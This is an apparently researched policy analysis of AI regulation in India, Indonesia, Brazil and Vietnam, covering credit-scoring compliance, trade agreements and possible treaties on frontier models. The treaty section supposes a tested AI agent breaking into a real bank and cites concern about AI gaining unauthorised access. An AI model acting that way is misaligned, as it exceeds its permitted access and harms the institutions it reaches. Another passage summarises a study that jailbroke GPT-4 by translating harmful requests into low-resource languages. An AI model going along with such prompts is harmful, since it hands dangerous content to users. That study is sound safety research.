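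Brazil's bill keeps the EU's division into banned, high-risk and other uses. Like the EU's act, it would cover foreign firms whose systems have effects in the country. Barbieri Advogados consider the biggest change to be the bill's separate chapter of rights, which would give people harmed by AI a direct ground for suing. They read the EU's act as mainly regulating a market. This slightly overstates the difference, since Article 86 of the act entitles people to an explanation of decisions that rely on most high-risk systems. But the bill would go further by also letting people contest a decision and have a human review it.

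Barbieri Advogados also compare the maximum fines in Brazil's bill with the EU's. The EU's highest fines, €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, apply only to banned uses. For most other breaches the EU maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent, which is still far above Brazil's.

The firm expects a compliance programme built for the EU to cover most of what Brazil would require. This seems right for documentation and human oversight, though the Chamber of Deputies may still change the bill, and it is not settled who would pay for harm. Similar rules do not by themselves make one country's assessment valid in another. It is unclear whether Vietnam's science ministry would accept an assessment done for the EU, so a cautious provider would do another one.

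### One credit model in four countries

Suppose a lender based in Singapore builds one credit-scoring model and uses it through subsidiaries in India, Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam. People apply for loans of about $500 on a phone app, and the model accepts or refuses them without a loan officer.

In India the subsidiary needs a licence from the Reserve Bank, so it must follow the Reserve Bank's 2025 digital lending rules. It may collect only the data it needs, with the borrower's consent, and its app may not read the phone's contacts, call logs or files. It must store the data in India, and if the parent processes any of it abroad, the parent must delete its copy within 24 hours. The FREE-AI report's recommendations are not binding on their own. An applicant has no general legal right to contest the model's decision.

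Indonesia's data law requires the lender to carry out an impact assessment and lets applicants object to the automated decision. The Financial Services Authority lets lending apps access only the phone's camera, microphone and location. The model would probably also be high-risk under the unsigned ethics regulation.

Brazil's data law lets a lender use personal data to protect credit without asking for consent. A person refused credit by a lender's model can request a review and ask which criteria the model used. A 2011 law on credit records bars registers from holding excessive information or sensitive details such as ethnic origin, health or religion. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice ruled that credit scoring is lawful but that a lender may owe damages if it uses such information. The AI bill might add little to these rules, given how the Senate treated credit scoring.

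Vietnam's data protection law of 2025 forbids a lender to score people from their credit information without their consent. The lender must also file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security. Under the AI law, it has to classify its scoring model by risk. A $500 loan is probably below the State Bank's threshold for the high-risk list, if the bank has set one. The medium-risk class doesn't seem to fit either, because a scoring model doesn't interact with people directly. The lender could therefore probably classify the model as low-risk and notify nobody, although the same model would be high-risk under the EU's act and Indonesia's draft.

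| Document | Where the lender can reuse it | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, its purpose and main data | All four countries | Mostly translation |
| Data protection impact assessment | Indonesia and Vietnam, and Brazil if the ANPD asks for one | Vietnam's official forms and the sections on local law |
| Tests for bias | All four, as evidence of care | Tests on local applicants, since the groups at risk differ |
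| Letter giving reasons for a refusal | All four, if it meets the strictest standard | Language and complaint contacts |
| Consent form | India, Indonesia and Vietnam | Wording under each data law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | All four, as background evidence | It replaces no legal duty anywhere |

The lender can manage most of the differences. If it asks everyone for consent, gives everyone reasons and never reads anyone's contacts, it will satisfy the stricter rules on those points in all four countries.

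Two problems are harder. India's storage rule prevents the parent from pooling customer records in Singapore for training and testing, so the parent must run the tests on Indian servers and send out only the results. Limits on sensitive data also make it harder to test for bias. India's guidelines recommend tests for bias against marginalised communities, but in Brazil the lender's credit records are not allowed to show an applicant's ethnic origin. To find out whether the model refuses black Brazilians more often, the lender would need to run a separate survey or estimate applicants' ethnic origin from something like their neighbourhood.

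The rules also leave gaps that the lender's paperwork cannot fill. None of the four states clearly requires the lender to test this model for bias before using it on small loans. In Indonesia, an applicant whose objection fails has no data authority to complain to, and in Brazil, another program may review the decision. If the lender also operated in the EU, its European compliance file would probably protect Indonesian applicants better than anything Indonesian law now requires.

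### Trade agreements and future AI rules

Trade agreements can restrict AI rules that a government has not written yet. The newest is ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which member states signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on data flows, payments, cyber security and AI. It takes effect 180 days after the signing, in mid-May 2027.

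The ASEAN agreement is binding, but its AI clauses may require little of members. Before the negotiations ended, JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, wrote that the AI provisions provided for cooperation and the exchange of good practice but lacked binding obligations. When the talks ended in June, ASEAN (2026) listed AI among the emerging technologies that the agreement covers. The final wording may be firmer. The agreement also lets members that are ready start a project while others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that ASEAN would then not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. For example, Singapore and Malaysia could accept each other's AI test reports without waiting for the rest.

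Technology companies want trade agreements to stop governments from demanding their source code as a condition of sale. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, published by ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN governments, explains that regulators may need the code to establish whether a system caused harm, malfunctioned or broke the law. Several ASEAN members already have laws that permit or require such access, so the exceptions in the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) matter as much as the rule.

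The United States and Indonesia signed a trade agreement on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026). Under Article 3.4, Indonesia may not require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business (text in World Trade Institute, *Indonesia*, 2026). A regulator or court can still demand the code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action. The rule does not apply to government procurement.

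Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), a critique by an American consumer group, warns that this clause makes it harder to hold AI systems to account. The warning is fair for checks before launch, because the clause would hinder Indonesia from examining the code of high-risk American systems before they went on sale. But the group leaves out the exception for investigations, which would let officials examine a lender's model after complaints. Model weights and training data are harder cases, because the exception does not name them and a company could call them proprietary knowledge.

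Public Citizen also fears that American firms will challenge AI rules as discriminatory even when they apply to everyone. Article 3.2 forbids measures that discriminate against US digital services but does not define discrimination. A duty that applied only to very large models, for example, would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies. The group notes that Malaysia's agreement with the United States has a footnote on the right to regulate in the public interest, while Indonesia's has none.

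Another clause comes closer to legally recognising a foreign check on AI than anything the four states have agreed among themselves. Indonesia must accept US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) marketing authorisation as sufficient evidence that a medical device made in the United States meets Indonesian requirements. The FDA treats many diagnostic programs as devices and has authorised more than a thousand that use AI. Indonesia could not insist on testing such a program on Indonesian patients first, even if its developer had trained it mostly on data from Americans. The clause does not require the FDA to accept Indonesian approvals in return. It also does not help the Singaporean lender, and the similar clause on technology products covers testing of goods such as phones and routers, not scoring services.

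The agreement apparently has no legal force yet. It takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm they have finished their domestic procedures, or on another date they choose. In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it "proposed". On 1 December, Indonesia's trade ministry was preparing to implement it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions* (2026).

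Indonesia's reason for signing has also weakened. According to Public Citizen, the United States agreed to cut a threatened 32 per cent tariff to 19 per cent, but the US Supreme Court then struck down the tariffs on which the agreement was based. Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026) reports that on 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18 per cent for Indonesia, 25 per cent for India and 35 per cent for Vietnam. Thailand, which had not signed such an agreement when Indonesia did, would face the same rate as Indonesia. The proposals are not final, and the complaints against Indonesia concern labour law, overcapacity and the processing of raw materials, not AI.

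Even so, Indonesian officials writing AI rules have reason to be careful. The agreement provides no tribunal for disputes. If the United States thinks Indonesia has broken a promise, it can act under its own law, which in practice means tariffs. Either side can leave on 30 days' notice.

India has committed itself to less. In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (February 2026), both countries agreed to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and to work towards digital trade rules in a later, full agreement. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads this as an Indian promise to remove barriers to digital trade. However, a senior Indian official told Surabhi (*India-US trade deal*, 2026) that digital trade was not part of the interim deal. That deal would give India six months to decide whether it accepts American or international standards for goods in certain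 sectors. The two governments hoped to sign it by the end of March (Outlook Business, *India–US Interim Deal Gives New Delhi Six Months to Decide*, 2026), but it is unclear whether they have. MeitY may therefore be drafting an AI law while Indian trade officials negotiate what it may contain.

Brazil and Vietnam had apparently signed no comparable agreement with the United States by early December 2026. Brazil faces a different kind of pressure, because in July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into its trade practices, including digital trade.

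### Easy to align, hard to recognise

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that states can align them faster because nobody has to change a law. ASEAN's record supports this. Its members wrote the AI guide in about a year, whereas the binding digital economy agreement took more than three years. The agreement's AI provisions probably commit members to little more than the guide does. Officials can also revise a guide when the technology changes, as ASEAN did for generative AI.

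A regulator that accepts a foreign check in place of its own needs to know who made the check and what happens if the result is false. For a voluntary promise, neither question has an answer. If an Indian lender promised to follow the *sutras* and its model turned out to be biased, Indonesia's Financial Services Authority would have no Indian ruling to rely on and no Indian office obliged to investigate.

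Voluntary schemes can avoid this problem if the rules bind the companies that join. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which began among Pacific Rim economies in 2011, work this way. An approved body certifies companies that apply, and a privacy authority in a company's home country can act if it breaks the rules. Singapore has accepted the certificate as a legal basis for sending personal data abroad since 2020, which it could do because a public authority could enforce the rules. However, only a few economies have joined, and companies have been slow to apply.

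Singapore will have a chance to try something similar for AI when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Goh (2026), in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, reports that it will seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance. A small agreement on credit models would be more useful than another list of principles, which would add little to the 2024 guide. Central banks and financial regulators already license lenders, cooperate on groups that operate in several countries and can punish false reports. They could agree on one format for bias tests and accept each other's results. A test report on recruitment software would be much less useful without a regulator to punish the firm that falsified it.

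## What guidance-based states can contribute to coordination on advanced AI

A few laboratories, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models, which diplomats usually call frontier models. No authority in India, Indonesia, Brazil or Vietnam has power over these laboratories comparable to a financial regulator's power to punish a lender that falsifies a bias test. The four states have written almost nothing about frontier models, but they have some influence over where the laboratories sell and run them.

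### What the rules say about the models themselves

To control advanced models, legislators can set a threshold for which models the rules cover, require tests before release, require reports of serious incidents, or control the large computing sites where companies train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. None of the four states has adopted such a threshold, and none requires developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

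Vietnam's rules do not classify a model until someone builds it into a specific system. Indonesia's ethics draft classifies AI by its use, so even the most capable model would be low-risk if it were used only to give out office hours. Brazil's bill addresses systemic risk, but Congress has not yet passed it.

India tried to control the release of models through an advisory in March 2024 but gave up after two weeks. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that by July policymakers were working towards a framework for the risks of frontier models. S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, pointed out that the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, was now "regulating access to certain frontier models". The consultation paper that might explain India's plans is late.

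Vietnam is the only one of the four that specifically requires AI incidents to be reported. None of them seems to restrict what AI models customers may train in a large data centre, though an Indian rule would help the government find out what they are training. Since 2022, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud companies to record who rents their machines and for what purpose, and to keep those records for at least five years.

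Malaysia has gone further and, since July 2025, has required anyone who exports advanced American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to give the government 30 days' notice. The rule responds to American concerns that chips were reaching China. It tracks where the chips go but not what people train on them. Still, unlike their counterparts in Indonesia and Brazil, Malaysian officials are gaining experience of checking AI hardware.

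### Who could test a model

India has the most testing capacity of the four, at least on paper. The government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres instead of a single laboratory. Its projects cover deepfake detection, bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms. These projects address the harms that Indian ministers mention most, but the government could not use them to find out whether a new model could break into a power company's network.

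India's institute could test models before release even though no Indian law entitles it to see them. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such legal right either, and it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. It would be harder for India's institute to recruit specialists in cyber security and biology, obtain secure computers, and give laboratories a reason to share their unreleased work.

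Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam apparently have no comparable institute, and Malaysia is still developing one. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of such institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only middle-income member, and India did not take part.

These countries do have an advantage in languages. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in November 2026 that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages that are scarce in training data, including Zulu and Guarani. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, while the same requests almost never worked in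 English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the panel's finding suggests that the gap between languages has not closed.

Testers in Jakarta or Durban could find weaknesses that a laboratory in California would miss, and anyone with a translation program could exploit those weaknesses from anywhere. This testing needs little computing power and no new law. In late 2024, Singapore's media authority ran a similar exercise to test for cultural bias, with participants from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand.

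### Why states that build few such models matter

India, Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam have about two billion people, a quarter of the world's population. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India alone. The Grok case in January showed that governments can use market access to change how a company offers a product. They have much less influence over training, because a company that loses its Indonesian customers can still train a model in Texas.

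Governments can also set conditions on the AI systems they buy. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, an interviewer asked the prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency. She agreed, and wanted it to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. A ministry could put that condition in a software contract without waiting for parliament. It would protect only the ministry's own systems, but that would still be useful if those systems run a tax office or a hospital.

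Some of these states also host AI data centres. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on one in Visakhapatnam, India, and the Malaysian state of Johor has become one of Asia's main sites. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory and cut its power. But companies can build elsewhere, so a country that imposed strict conditions alone would probably lose some of the investment.

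Downloadable models give these governments a different reason to take part. The UN panel advised countries that they need not build the most advanced systems, since they can adapt open-weight models, which anyone may download (Koran Jakarta's *PBB* (2026)). This is good economic advice for Indonesia or Vietnam, but it means that a firm in Surabaya may run a model for years without contact with its developer. If researchers later find that the model can help design malware, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Only the government of the country where a copy runs can then act against the person running it. The panel also wanted effective safeguards on frontier models before and during deployment, and for downloadable models the safeguards before deployment matter more.

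The last source of influence is voting in the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, including the two that are home to the laboratories.

### Summits, the United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

India, Indonesia and Brazil joined the first large statement on the risks of frontier models, the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain organised in November 2023. Their participation in later texts has been less consistent.

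| Text | India | Indonesia | Brazil | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (agreement open from July 2026) | Apparently not | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |

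In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The programme covered farming, health and access to computing more than catastrophic risk. According to AFP, 91 countries and organisations backed the closing declaration, which campaigners called too generic. That criticism is fair. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which was easy for them because it imposes no obligations. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

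Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with the support of 22 leaders (President of the Republic of Finland 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders of South Africa, Kazakhstan and Kenya signed, so at least some middle-income states support these measures. South Africa signed five months after its government withdrew its own draft AI policy.

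France gathered support for a similar text in Paris on 9 November. The published version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised to set up ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also want to align how they classify incidents and to publish their non-sensitive test results in one format. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the supporters, so some of the four states may have joined since the launch.

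The UN's work on AI covers many more countries. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and approved the panel's 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. One member is Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee that wrote India's guidelines. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

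At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But a mention in a speech commits a leader to little, and the leaders took different positions.

Guterres made the most ambitious proposal at the summit in Barbados, which the UN hosted with Mottley's government. He asked member states to write a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight (Utomo, 2026, *PBB Desak Negara Susun Kerangka Manajemen Risiko AI dalam Setahun*). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he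 also wanted more openness about near misses, events that almost caused harm. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do most of this.

China offers another forum. Its foreign minister and representatives of 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brazil was among the signatories (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)), and Indonesia's coordinating minister for the economy signed for his country (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). A Vietnamese diplomat in Beijing signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

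The World AI Cooperation Organization is too new to judge. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a post relaying a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, reports that China ratified the agreement in November and that the organisation has 38 founding members. The ministry's spokesman stressed practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. China's public descriptions of the agreement mention safety as an aim but do not mention tests, incident reports or limits on training. It is unclear whether Indonesia, Brazil or Vietnam has ratified it.

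Three of the four states have thus joined a body that offers help with AI, but none was at the launch of the two texts that ask for controls on advanced models. This was not a choice between China and Europe, since Finland's text remained open for signature and Kazakhstan signed both it and the Shanghai agreement. India, which apparently stayed out of the Shanghai body, has discussed AI regulation with the EU and in Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and other materials for AI.

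### A treaty these states might sign

Suppose the states in this group agreed to report serious AI incidents to a shared international body and to bar anyone from training a model above a set size without a licence. Size would be measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as in the EU's AI Act. The table lists each state's closest existing equivalents and adds Malaysia because of its data centres.

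| State | Nearest duty to report | What that duty misses | Nearest control on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Cyber incidents, to CERT-In within six hours | Harm without a cyber incident | Records of cloud customers; conditions on subsidised chips |
| Indonesia | Serious system failures caused by outsiders, at the first opportunity | Systems that fail by themselves | Business licences for AI programming firms |
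| Brazil | Personal data breaches, to the ANPD within three working days | Incidents that involve no personal data | None |
| Vietnam | Serious AI incidents, within 72 hours or five working days | Probably events in a laboratory before release | None |
| Malaysia | Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, within six hours | Incidents at other firms | Notice before advanced American chips leave the country |

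The leaders who signed the September call were worried that capable AI systems had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". If a company were testing an AI agent in a Mumbai data centre and the agent broke into a real bank, the bank would have to tell CERT-In within six hours. CERT-In's list of reportable incidents already includes attacks on AI systems, and officials could add attacks by AI systems without going to Parliament.

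If the company's staff notice the agent's plan and stop it, other laboratories may learn more from this near miss than from the break-in, but none of the five duties clearly covers it. Nor do they clearly cover a case in which a chatbot gives somebody workable instructions for making a toxin and the police find out before anyone is harmed. India, Brazil and Malaysia would need a new statute, or at least a new power under an existing one, to cover such events. Vietnam could probably extend its decree. Indonesia could add a reporting duty, though with weak penalties, to the presidential regulation that is waiting for a signature, and its ministry has already drafted clauses on incident reports.

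The training limit is much harder, and the obstacles differ from state to state.

India's government can sign a treaty without Parliament's approval, so it could join within weeks. But it cannot take away a private company's freedom to do business except by law, and the IT Act contains no power to license models. The constitution lets Parliament legislate on any subject to carry out a treaty. Until Parliament did so, the government could impose the limit only on users of the chips it subsidises, through their terms of access. The limit would not bind a company that trained on its own chips.

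Indonesia's government decides by regulation which lines of business need a licence, and AI programming is already a listed line. The government could probably require AI programming firms to seek approval for large training runs and withdraw the licence of any firm that did not. This would be a clumsy tool, because a foreign company that only rented machines in Batam might not count as an Indonesian AI programming firm. Imposing prison terms would require a statute. The treaty would probably require one too, since Indonesia's 2000 law on treaties requires parliament to approve by statute any treaty that creates new legal rules.

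Under Brazil's constitution, only a law can require people to do something or forbid it, and no Brazilian regulator has authority over model training itself. The data protection authority (ANPD) stopped Meta's training because it involved personal data, and could not have done so otherwise. However, a treaty that Congress approves normally has the same rank as an ordinary statute, so one vote could both accept an international duty and make it law. Brazil would still need a body to issue licences, and the AI bill that Congress has spent three years on does not provide for licensing.

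Vietnam's AI Law lets officials suspend dangerous systems, but a model in training is not yet a system in use. Only the National Assembly can change the investment law's list of businesses that need special conditions, so a ministry could not add AI training by circular. The assembly could add it at its next session. It could also declare that the treaty applies directly, as Vietnam's 2016 law on treaties allows.

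Malaysia's notice rule for chips covers exports and transit, so it does not apply to a company that keeps its chips in Johor and trains AI on them there. The planned AI Governance Bill would be the natural place for a licence requirement. The government has not yet tabled the bill, so adding the requirement would be easier now than after parliament has passed it.

The level of the limit matters as much as who enforces it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction, proposed a limit of 10^24 operations, with governments monitoring runs above 10^22. The EU's figure is 10^25. At that level hardly any company in the five states would need a licence today, so their governments would give up little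 and would mainly be promising not to host runs that others had banned. At the lower levels the rule might apply to Indian companies. In February 2026, for example, the start-up Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model trained on subsidised chips.

Any fixed limit on computing also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The treaty would need a quick way to revise the limit, and each state would need rules it could update to match. Vietnam's short statute, with a list that the Prime Minister can change, suits this better than a figure written into a Brazilian law.

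### Joining quickly and keeping the promise

Some people expect states without detailed AI laws to be good partners for an agreement on advanced AI, because they have no existing rules to defend. A government with detailed AI laws has to check every clause of a treaty against them, while a ministry that relies on guidance can issue a new text in days. Treaties can accommodate the use of guidance. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024, lets each party choose "legislative, administrative, or other measures" to carry it out (Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*).

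The argument holds for the reporting duty. India could widen what it already collects, and reporting to an international body would take nothing from anyone except some commercial secrecy. The argument fails for the training limit, because carrying that out requires existing power to order companies to comply. India's flexibility could let it sign fastest, but it would have no power to stop a private company, while the state with an AI statute would be among the quickest to comply.

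This leads critics to a harsher view, that a promise without domestic law is worth little. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris text lacks teeth. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who contributed to drafting the Council of Europe convention, told Reuters that negotiators had "watered down" the text into broad principles. Indonesia is a good example for the critics, because it still has no data protection authority and so is unlikely to have inspectors in data centres soon.

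The same doubt applies to the United States, which has the most laboratories. Utomo notes that the American government has so far preferred voluntary safety standards, and that technology executives hosted by President Donald Trump in September 2026 agreed to a voluntary code. If the United States can ask for trust on that basis, it is hard to insist that Vietnam pass a statute first. The American risk is also greater, because a broken promise there could involve the world's most capable model, while a broken Indonesian promise would probably involve a copy of someone else's model.

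Credibility also depends on whether outsiders can check that a state is keeping its commitments. They could compare incident reports with press coverage and laboratories' disclosures, and would soon notice if a government never reported anything. Checking a training limit requires access to data centres or a reliable count of chips. Inspectors need a statute to enter private buildings, but passing one would add little to a promise unless the state also had inspectors.

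### Whose rules, and who benefits

Supporters of the third position say the leading powers are writing the rules around their own fears and leaving out what poorer countries need. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem by developing its own models (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Such a right would be hard to reconcile with a foreign limit on training, although he was not discussing one. Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* (2026) reports that he asked for greater inclusion of the Global South the same week, while others sought oversight of frontier models.

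Others were blunter. Nigeria's president refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", in a statement that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Prabowo Subianto of Indonesia told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that developing countries must not merely consume technology and need access to AI, skills and research (Antara News' *Prabowo urges developing countries to play role in AI development* (2026)). Two civil society networks, which object to the companies as much as to the rules, had asked the UN Dialogue in July for an AI model led by the Global South and based on rights and environmental limits (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement*).

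These complaints are not a rejection of safety rules. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said in October that her country agreed "not necessarily with slowing down AI itself" but with building in safety from the start, and that doing so takes time (Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026)). For a laboratory that has to spend several more months on tests before each release, that might be little different from a slowdown.

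The complaint about gatekeeping is strongest against the training limit. A limit set just below what the American and Chinese laboratories already do would let them keep their lead while holding everyone else to the limit. India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 for much the same reason, because the treaty lets five states keep weapons it forbids to others. A limit that also bound the leading laboratories would address much of the objection, but no group of middle-income states can impose one.

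Some researchers think that less powerful states could start without the superpowers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such states bind themselves first and use trade measures to press the superpowers to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) makes a milder proposal. An international body would certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly, and members would refuse imports that contain AI from countries without a certificate. Similarly, Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets.

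Both plans need large markets, so India, Indonesia and Brazil would be valuable members, but the plans also carry risks for these countries. Under Trager's scheme, an Indian software company could lose its European customers because Parliament had not yet passed an AI law, even if the company's products were safe. Indonesia's trade agreement with Washington, once it takes effect, would also make a trade barrier against American models an obvious target for a challenge.

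The Montreal Protocol of 1987 suggests a way to bring reluctant countries into an agreement. It limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that did not join. India and China held back, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and that substitutes would be expensive. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and both countries joined within two years. The protocol also gave developing countries ten more years to meet the limits.

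An AI treaty could make a similar offer. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed that governments, companies and charities give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity. Neither proposal makes the help conditional on incident reports or a training limit. Negotiators could add those conditions to the pools' terms of use, much as India could for its own subsidised chips. A government that accepted them would be bound in its use of the pooled chips without needing a new statute. Companies that own their chips would not be covered until their parliaments passed legislation.
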